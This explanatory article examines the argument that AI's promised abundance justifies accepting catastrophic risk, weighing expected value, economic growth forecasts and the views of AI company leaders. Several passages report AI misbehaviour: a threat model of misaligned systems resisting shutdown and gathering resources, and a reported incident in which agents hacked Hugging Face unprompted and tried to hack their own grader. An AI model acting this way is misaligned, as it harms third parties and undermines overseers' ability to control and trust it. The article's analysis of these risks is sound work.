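# Promises of abundance as a reason to accept catastrophic AI risk

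## What is the argument from abundance?

The argument from abundance is that the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are so large that development should continue despite a risk of catastrophe. Its defenders, who include developers, investors and philosophers, expect AI to end poverty and most disease, and perhaps to halt ageing. They usually have in mind superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Unlike ordinary optimists about technology, they grant that the outcome could be catastrophic.

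One version appears in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited means. Its author wants faster AI development because it would bring the billions of people now alive quicker medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider range of products. The author thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, but would still accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. The author would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because too many people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. The author deliberately leaves the far future out of this calculation, arguing that experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over thirty years, so nobody should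 claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years.

The essay also argues that an AI system able to kill everyone, say by inventing molecular machines as refined as living cells, would be able to cure ageing, so anyone who fears the technology that much should expect great benefits from it. Such a system could do either, but what it actually does would depend on its goals and on who controls it, so the argument still needs a separate claim about how likely each outcome is.

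Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI would bring enormous benefits.
2. Those benefits are likely enough to count in the decision.
3. No safer route would bring them as soon, or at all.
4. They outweigh the risk of catastrophe.
5. The people who decide to go ahead are entitled to make that decision.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, and any one of them can be false even if the other four are true. Someone may believe that superintelligence would cure cancer and still think that slower medical research would cure it without the danger. Someone else may find the gamble attractive but deny that anyone has the right to take it on behalf of others. A reader commenting on *The costs of caution*, another essay on the same forum, compared the choice to boarding an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing and a utopia at the other end. Some people might well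 board it, but with global AI development everyone has to. Later sections examine each premise.

### Cheap goods and goods that stay scarce

Writers on AI often call the promised state post-scarcity, meaning that most goods and services take so little labour and money to provide that lacking them no longer limits people's lives. Taken literally, the word is too strong. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects information, design, analysis and other products of thinking to cost very little, while land, energy and human time remain limited. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds minerals, computing power and attention to the list of things that would stay limited after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that in a fantastically rich world without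 space travel, people could spend much of the new wealth on housing, as they already do in rich countries.

The economist Fred Hirsch worked out the underlying distinction in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His "material economy" covers whatever people and machines can produce in growing quantities without loss of quality, such as food or clothing, while his "positional economy" covers what stays scarce however productive everyone becomes. Hirsch never defined positional goods precisely, so Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition: they are scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a decline in quality, at least in the short or medium term. The limit may be physical, as with paintings by Old Masters. It may also come from people's motives, since a status symbol stops conferring status once everyone owns it. Use can also spoil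 the good, as when too many people visit a little-known holiday spot.

Such goods go to whoever has the most money or the best qualifications. Suppose two houses are for sale on the best street in a town, and the two highest bidders get them. If AI makes every bidder ten times richer, the same two people will probably get the houses, at a higher price. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the same book, Hirsch concludes that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership, and that extra output benefits people less as these motives become more important.

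Some experimental evidence supports this. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes a study with Kristof Madarasz in which people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled once they learned that a random group of others could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they cannot have been showing off. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and exclusivity (one copy instead of many) raised the value of human-made prints by 44% but of AI-generated prints by only 21%. Imas infers that as machines make commodities cheap, spending will move towards things whose value depends on a particular human being. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly forecasts that people will pay a premium for another person's undivided attention because nobody can mass-produce it. However, the experiments measure what people will pay, not how much worse off they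 are without the exclusive thing.

Positional goods weaken the first premise more for people who are already comfortable than for the very poor. AI could make material goods such as food and medicine cheap for families that cannot afford enough of them, but a house by the sea is a positional good, and no rise in output will supply one to every comfortable family that wants one. Growth figures will therefore tend to overstate how much abundance would help people who are already comfortable, though they do not have this bias for the very poor, provided the goods reach them.

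### Three kinds of benefit

"Abundance" usually covers three promises, and the fourth premise looks different for each of them.

One promised benefit of abundance is more consumption, through higher incomes, lower prices and new products. Each extra unit of income adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A hundredfold rise in income therefore need not make a life close to a hundred times better.

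Better health and longer life are a separate promise. About 150,000 people die every day, and five million families a year lose a child under five, according to *The costs of caution*. The essay estimates that AI able to do the work of human scientists could replace tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of better ones, so that a cure for cancer that might otherwise have come in 2200 could arrive within years. This benefit and the risk can both be measured in years of life, which makes them easier to compare than income and extinction. Health is also mostly not a positional good, since one person's recovery doesn't make another's less valuable.

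Advocates also hope that AI will protect humanity against other dangers. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Aaronson calls this number a "Faust parameter". It is a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given decision rule still says to go ahead. Suppose humanity faces a 5% chance of extinction this century without AI, and AI would reduce that to 1%. AI could then carry its own extinction risk of about 4% and leave the overall chance of survival unchanged, before counting other benefits such as cures and cheaper goods. If AI would reduce the other dangers only to 4.5%, the risk permissible on this ground falls to about 0.5%.

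Häggström warns that such a limit has to apply to the whole course of AI development rather than to each model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one too, and for rival companies' models. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance that humanity has survived falls below one half.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a large part of humanity. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard account, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), lists four forms: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches mature technology; a mature civilisation that is flawed beyond repair; and a good mature civilisation that later ruins itself.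 Extinction counts only if it comes early because, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point in any case, at the latest with the heat death of the universe.

Häggström's short account of how AI might do this has two parts. People may soon build machines far better than humans at the things that matter for taking control of the world. And unless the builders manage to give those machines the right goals, the machines may pursue other ones. The second part could happen because developers cannot fully predict what an AI system will learn in training. In an example from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This mistake is harmless in a game, but a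 far more capable system could also learn the wrong goal. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help it achieve almost any such goal, and people who tried to stop it would be facing a system that plans better than they do.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a loss of control: the system must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them against human oversight, and people must deploy it where it can do so. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider extinction plausible, while others hold that AI will never have the capabilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports evidence that present systems already use limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios. It also describes a slower route, in which people gradually hand over economic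 and political influence until they cannot take it back.

The essay that opened this section contains an unusual objection to the word "existential". An asteroid would leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed humanity would remain and might build their own civilisation, so the loss would be the eight billion people now alive and not the whole future. Bostrom's definition partly allows for this, since it takes "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth. But Bostrom also notes that if another species evolved after us, there is no guarantee it would have the qualities we have reason to value. The same doubt applies to machines. Human extinction is an existential catastrophe on the definition used above, regardless of who comes afterwards.

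### Expected value

Most attempts to weigh benefits against risk use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning £50 and a 90% chance of winning nothing has an expected value of £5.

The same sum works for lives, and it reproduces the two verdicts in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Take eight billion people, and assume that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay costs about 55 million lives and a decade's delay about 550 million. (The essay has "nearly a billion" for the decade, which is more than everyone who would die in ten years at that rate.)

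| Delay | Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved by the cut | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 points | 800 million | 55 million |
| 10 years | 1 point | 80 million | 550 million |

Only the first delay is worthwhile, as the essay concludes. But the case against the second depends heavily on the assumption about medicine. If AI would prevent only one death in ten over that decade, the second delay would save 80 million lives and lose 55 million, making it worthwhile. The second premise, about how likely the benefits are, therefore needs separate support.

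The calculation also depends on whose lives are counted. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Using Bostrom's conservative figure for the people who could still live on Earth, 10<sup>16</sup>, raises the expected loss to ten billion lives. Häggström hesitates to rely much on either number, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses leads to strange conclusions, and decision theorists have not settled when the practice is sound. This worry matters less if the risk from AI is large. Häggström puts that risk in double-digit percentages, while the essay's author thinks it is very low.

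### Benefits lost and benefits delayed

The third premise conflates two claims: that caution would delay the benefits, and that it would forfeit them. If caution meant that humanity never developed advanced technology, the result would be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom places in the same category as extinction. He mentions one way this could happen, a stable world regime that blocks further technological change, though the present pace of change makes a plateau look less imminent. Advocates would have a much stronger case if they could show that humanity must develop the technology now or never get another chance.

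*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that choice as a false dichotomy. It argues that research into treatments can continue without superintelligence, and that superintelligence would kill the patients it was meant to save. The first point does not depend on how likely catastrophe is, but the second assumes it is close to certain, which advocates deny.

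If the benefits are only delayed, the size of the loss depends on whose loss is measured. Suppose abundance would last until a date 1,000 years from now, with every year of it worth the same. Humanity as a whole then loses 1% of the total from a ten-year delay and saves about 1% from a one-point cut in extinction risk. So the bargain that looked bad in the table roughly breaks even, and over a longer horizon it becomes a good one. The author who rejected the bargain would answer that nobody can show that a delay improves matters so far ahead, since it may only postpone the same transition to a world run by AI.

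People who die during the delay, however, never receive the benefit. In the essay on the costs of caution, the writer, whose grandparents are in their nineties, thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living more than a few more years, but still wants development to slow down.

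## Who argues this way, and what do they say?

The heads of several AI companies now expect enormous benefits from AI but also want its development to slow down. Few prominent advocates both admit a catastrophic risk and offer abundance as the reason to accept it. Some deny the risk. Others accept only lesser harms for the sake of the benefits, or describe abundance as something to hope for if all goes well.

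### Andreessen, Musk and Hassabis

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". But he does not believe that AI might kill everyone. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published earlier the same year, he called that fear a category error, because he sees AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, with no wish to kill anybody. If he is right, delay only does harm, but he gives no reason to accept the danger if it is real. Calling the deaths murder also assumes that failing to bring about a cure is as bad as killing the patient, which would make someone who pays for an opera house instead of a malaria trial a murderer.

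Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has come closer to the full argument. He predicts that AI and robots will bring a "universal high income", with no shortage of goods or services. At a conference in March 2024 he put the chance that AI will end humanity at about 10% or 20%, and said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one.

Musk gave no calculation, but it is easy to work out what he has to believe. At a 20% risk, the gamble has a positive expected value only if the gain from success is more than a quarter of the loss from extinction, since 0.8 times the gain must exceed 0.2 times the loss. At 10%, the gain must be more than a ninth of the loss. A family without clean water might well value abundance that highly. A comfortable family, which already has most of what money can buy, might not. In July 2025, while presenting a new model, Musk added that even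 if AI turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it. That is a reason for him, though hardly for anyone else. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out a much more careful version of the argument in a 2026 paper.)

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hopes AI will bring "radical abundance" if people handle the technology well. He has declined to put a number on the risk, but says it is not zero and probably not negligible. In an August 2025 interview with the Guardian, he said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and build more systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, perhaps curing cancer in the process. His promise of abundance is therefore not an argument for racing towards superintelligence. If narrow scientific systems can deliver many of the cures, the third premise of the argument from abundance, that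 no safer route exists, looks weaker.

### Altman

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made his best-known promise of abundance in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He imagined researchers doing a decade's work in a year or even a month, and robots building more robots. As downsides, he listed the loss of whole classes of jobs and the damage that a small fault can do in a system with hundreds of millions of users.

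In the essay, Altman proposed first solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and then making superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. He gave no probability of catastrophe and didn't ask anyone to accept one. Taken literally, his proposal counts against haste, because abundance has to wait for a problem that nobody has solved. The blogger thezvi objected to the essay's tone in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

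In October 2026, Sam Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*. He would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm. But he excluded "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI. He had also told Fortune that a 10% chance of AI killing people this decade would be too high, and that OpenAI had never taken such a risk and never would. His cutoff is therefore below 10%, but he has not said what it is.

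This division is reasonable as long as the two sorts of harm have separate causes. A bank can refund the victim of a scam, and society can pay for many scams out of a large gain, but nobody can make up for an extinction. But one event can belong to both sorts. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked unprompted into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so on Altman's terms it could pass as one of the bad things the world should put up with. His rival Dario Amodei saw it as a small-scale rehearsal for a catastrophe. Regulating hacks lightly also means fewer checks on the systems that might one day escape control.

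At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked all the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. They called it "imperative" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to keep building smarter AI, for science and medicine, among other things. Yet Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They want limits even on perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand.

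Altman then defended the limits on the podcast of Andreessen's own investment firm. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, he called himself a natural accelerationist who had reached the conclusion with regret. He was not confident that things would go well for people if AI systems took over building better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also criticised his industry's sales pitch, which he describes in the Chinese text of the interview, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), as an implicit offer of material plenty in exchange for people's freedom and their say over the future, rather like life as a happy pet. He thinks this is the wrong goal as well as bad publicity. On this view, a rich world could still be a failure, much as Bostrom counts a flawed and unchangeable civilisation as an existential catastrophe.

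In the same interview, Altman said he could no longer predict with any confidence what would happen in 2029, though eighteen months earlier he had been describing the 2030s.

### Amodei

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has changed position on speed more visibly than any other advocate. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is still the most detailed promise from the head of an AI company. It suggests that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, defeat most infectious disease and cancer, and help poor countries catch up. Amodei explained that he usually talked about the risks because they were all that stood between humanity and this future. He treated the benefits as a reason to reduce the danger and did not ask readers to accept it in return.

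Dario Amodei published a companion essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack institutions mature enough to handle it. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his complaint that public discussion had swung from exaggerated doom to talk of opportunity, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He still considered stopping AI or slowing it substantially untenable, because other companies and authoritarian states would continue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued the essay's remedies more than its warnings, while *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, compared Amodei's faith that humanity will pull through at the last minute to the luck of Inspector Clouseau.

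By June, Amodei was asking for binding rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models, much as regulators certify aircraft, and that governments have the power to block unsafe ones. But he wanted medicines approved faster. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, and he urged regulators to prepare for faster methods, such as computer models that replace some animal tests. This matters for the argument from abundance because part of the wait for cures doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, and a government could shorten that part without adding to the risk from AI.

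In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He began by repeating the promise that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create a world of abundance. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

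Amodei's estimate of the benefits did not shrink between 2024 and 2026, but he changed his mind about how useful extra time would be. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 do show such behaviour and researchers can experiment on them, so he now thinks that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. Someone can therefore favour speed at one time and restraint at another without losing their belief in abundance.

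Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, describes a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The worry about rival states is a separate argument. It would apply even if AI promised only modest benefits, provided others really would go ahead.

In the November essay, Amodei also objects to the usual question of whether the benefits are worth the risks. He says people who ask this imagine "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, when the chance depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the choice as all or nothing. But some risk will remain after developers have taken every precaution they intend to, and someone must then decide whether it is low enough. Amodei says that the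 right choices can make it very small and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but he gives no figure for the level of risk at which it would stop.

### Their own estimates of the risk

In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. He included misuse and conflict between states as well as AI escaping control, so this is not an estimate of extinction alone. In the same answer, he said the other 75 to 90% might include cures for cancer and much longer lives. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk.

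These numbers are personal judgements about different events over different periods, but they help show where people disagree. Musk accepted a risk of 10% or more in 2024, while Altman called 10% unacceptable in 2026, so they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Altman and Hubinger disagree about how large the risk is. If Hubinger's estimate is right, the world already faces a risk that Altman says nobody should take.

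Suppose a two-year delay would lower the risk of AI killing all eight billion people from 10% to 8%, saving 160 million expected lives. The United Nations estimates that about 62 million people die each year, so even if AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, the delay would lead to at most about 124 million deaths. If the delay lowered the risk only to 9%, it would save 80 million expected lives and might not be worthwhile. So for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and counts only present lives, the case for going ahead quickly holds only if waiting would do little to make AI safer.

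### Investors, regulators and staff

AI companies present the promise of abundance to investors as revenue. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic spoke of a possible market of 30 trillion dollars before its planned stock market listing. That is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output. Yet the same technology is supposed to make most goods and services very cheap. Both can be true only if people buy enough more to make up for the lower prices, or if sellers keep prices well above cost, in which case customers get less of the abundance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the money at stake a "trap" because so large a prize makes it hard for a society to restrain the technology. Quartz read the essay where he wrote this as partly a "positioning statement" for his company.

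Advocates also use the promise of abundance to argue against regulation. Andreessen's charge of murder applies to any rule that slows AI, whatever the rule is for. Altman makes the narrower claim that light regulation will let some bad things happen while society learns to cope with them, but that the good will far exceed the harm. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, took this as a request to excuse the industry while its models break into other organisations' systems. But Altman also supports limits on superintelligence, and in September he told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves. Amodei's proposals show that someone can believe in the benefits and still support strict rules for AI itself.

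People at the companies also cite the benefits to explain why they do the work. Amodei trained as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would be the best way to speed up the search for treatments. Once he understood the dangers, he faced what he calls the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. He concluded that a careful company could make AI less dangerous than it would otherwise be, because rivals copy safety practices that attract good recruits. So he wants AI to exist because of its benefits, but he justifies helping to build it by claiming that Anthropic lowers the risk. That claim could be false even if every promised cure arrived, because a company at the front of the field also speeds up everyone else, as he admits.

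### Ideology and marketing

Some critics object to weighing the promises against the risks at all. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to seven related movements, whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Gebru and Torres, these movements share members, funders and a dream of technological utopia, and they inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this dream lets companies present systems that harm people today as steps towards the good of all humanity. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction come from the same circle, and both draw attention away from workers and from people whom existing systems treat unfairly.

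Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes a similar case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He finds visions of superintelligence, endless growth and escape from death scientifically weak, and thinks they appeal to billionaires because they turn every human problem into a technical one that is profitable to solve. *Artificial Power* (2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence shuts down discussion of AI's present harms, because almost any harm looks small beside the promise of a machine that will cure disease and fix the climate.

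Less hostile readers have also noticed the self-interest behind the message. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in a pro-growth newsletter, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and raises the possibility that his timeline is too optimistic. After the Politico interview, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus paraphrased Altman as telling the public to "suck it up" so that the companies could become rich and powerful. By contrast, Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the suspicion that Amodei spreads fear to protect his market position, and believes he feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

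A claim can be true whatever the motive for making it. A cancer drug may work even though its maker wants to sell it, and anyone can read a published drug trial. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim. When Altman says that OpenAI's latest internal models have proved most intuitions about the limits of AI wrong, people outside the company mostly have to take his word for it, so his interest in being believed is a good reason for caution.

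One weakness of the marketing theory is that it fits too many observations. If promises of abundance are advertising, and warnings of extinction are also advertising because they make the product sound powerful, then nothing an executive says could count against the theory. The sacrifices companies make are better evidence. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Tangermann, OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models after one showed too many signs of dangerous behaviour. Such delays cost money, so they are hard to dismiss as mere talk, but they are not conclusive. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a leader may have less to lose from a slower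 race than its rivals do.

Gebru and Torres also make an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose and known conditions of use. A system meant to do anything, anywhere, has neither, so nobody can use such tests to show that it is safe. They recommend building AI for defined tasks instead, which would keep some of the medical benefits, such as better tools for finding drugs, but give up the promise of a machine that does everything.

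## Can economic abundance be forecast?

People can check a forecast afterwards only if it has a measurable outcome and a date. To judge it in advance, they also need an explanation of how the outcome would come about and a record of comparable past cases. Forecasts about AI are especially hard to judge because, as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out, they combine the question of how capable the systems will become with the question of how quickly firms and households will put them to use. A forecaster who is right about capabilities can still be badly wrong about adoption.

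Sam Altman promises that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s through robots that build more robots, but he doesn't give a number. Electricity prices could fall by 20% or by 90%, and either might count as success. Computing is the closest precedent, and it is discouraging. According to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet US growth stayed at roughly 2% a year.

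Dario Amodei was more precise in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In what he called a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Ten years at that rate would multiply their output by six. Anyone could measure this growth and compare it with past cases. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades, which is half the rate in Amodei's scenario, and no large country has sustained 20%. The timing also depends on when powerful AI arrives, and Amodei offered the figure as a goal, so slower growth would not prove him wrong.

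### How growth could explode

An economy produces things with capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. It can turn part of its output into more machines but not into more workers, and each extra machine adds less than the last if there are no more workers to run it. So in the long run, income per person grows only as fast as people find better ways of producing things. Advanced AI could remove this limit in three steps.

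The first is that machines take over production. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) starts from a simple model in which growth in income per person equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of tasks that still need people. If technology improves by 1.33% a year and people do two thirds of the tasks, income grows by 2% a year. If people do a third of the tasks, it grows by 4%, and if they do a tenth, by 13%, because each year's output buys machines that can do almost all the work. Jones notes that this is hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, when firms automated a great deal and growth did not speed up.

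If machines do all the research, the number of new ideas per year in Jones's model is K × A<sup>φ</sup>, where K is the stock of machines and A is the stock of existing ideas. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make the next one easier and negative if they make it harder. The number of human researchers no longer appears in the equation.

New ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI, and the AI produces more ideas. If φ is above zero, each doubling of income can take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second ten, the third five, and so on, income in the model becomes infinite after 40 years. Actual income can't become infinite, so the model must break down before then, but growth could still become far faster than any on record.

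In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, which would double it in less than three years. According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, assuming that someone develops AI able to replace human labour broadly. The overall chance is lower for anyone who doubts that such AI will be developed.

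### How bottlenecks slow it down

Growth models can also include tasks that are essential and stay hard, which economists call weak links or bottlenecks. Suppose a product takes ten steps, each needing an hour of work, and AI takes over nine of them so that they need no human labor. A worker who used to make one product in ten hours can now make one every hour, so output can rise tenfold if every worker can do the tenth step. If only the people already doing that step are qualified for it, output does not rise. In both cases, output then grows only as fast as people get faster at the tenth step. If they get 1% faster each year, output grows by 1% a year.

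In real economies, people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. It is zero in the example, where they cannot do it at all. If it is one or above, enough of the free tasks can make up for any shortage of the rest. The table shows the result when 90% of tasks become free and the amount of work on the other 10% stays the same, assuming all tasks matter equally at the start.

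| Elasticity of substitution | Output afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times as high |
| 0.5 | 10 times as high |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times as high |
| 1 or more | no limit |

For elasticities σ below one, output rises by a factor of 10<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, so a modest change in the assumed σ changes the forecast enormously. Even the tenfold gain in the middle row is substantial, since an economy growing at 2% a year would need about 116 years to achieve it.

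Jones thinks σ is well below one. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so he calculates that unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports a bolder calculation. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. The formula behind the table gives that result if σ is 0.2, but output would double if σ were 0.5.

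*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to build such a model on past data. It estimates that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. It also finds that past growth came mostly from handing more tasks to machines. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost, even though existing machines would have kept improving.

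Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. One weakness is that they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

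Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the quarrel to these weak links. Economists treat them as a serious limit, while many AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years. The optimists can reasonably reply that the historical evidence comes from a period in which every machine left some tasks to people, so it can't show that an AI able to do all of them would leave any bottleneck. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, accept that such a system would replace human thinking in every essential task. Physical equipment, especially computing hardware and robots, would then be scarce, so even with all thinking automated, output could grow only as fast as the economy built more of it.

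### What forecasters expect

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or less than 1% over a decade. He started from the tasks that AI could do at the time and judged that most were of low value or not yet reliably automatable. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. AI has since become able to do many more tasks, so Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, though his method of counting tasks and savings still works.

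Karger and colleagues ran the newest large survey between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). In every group, the median respondent expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above official projections. Respondents' reasons for not predicting faster growth included ageing populations, slow adoption and infrastructure shortages.

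The survey also asked what would happen if AI progress by 2030 was "rapid", with AI doing years of research in months or days and robots able to help in any home or factory. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey's organisers, reports that economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, while the AI specialists expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Over 25 years, these rates lead to very different economies:

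| Annual growth | Whose number | Size of economy after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | typical long-run official and private projection | 1.5 |
| 2.5% | median survey respondent | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | economists, if AI progress is rapid | 2.4 |
| 5.3% | AI specialists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.6 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | about 700 |

The respondents disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. AI has advanced quickly since February 2026, which is a good reason to raise the 14% probability given to rapid progress. But an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast only to about 3.5%, because that was already the forecast for that scenario. To forecast growth anywhere near 30%, economists would have to change their minds about bottlenecks.

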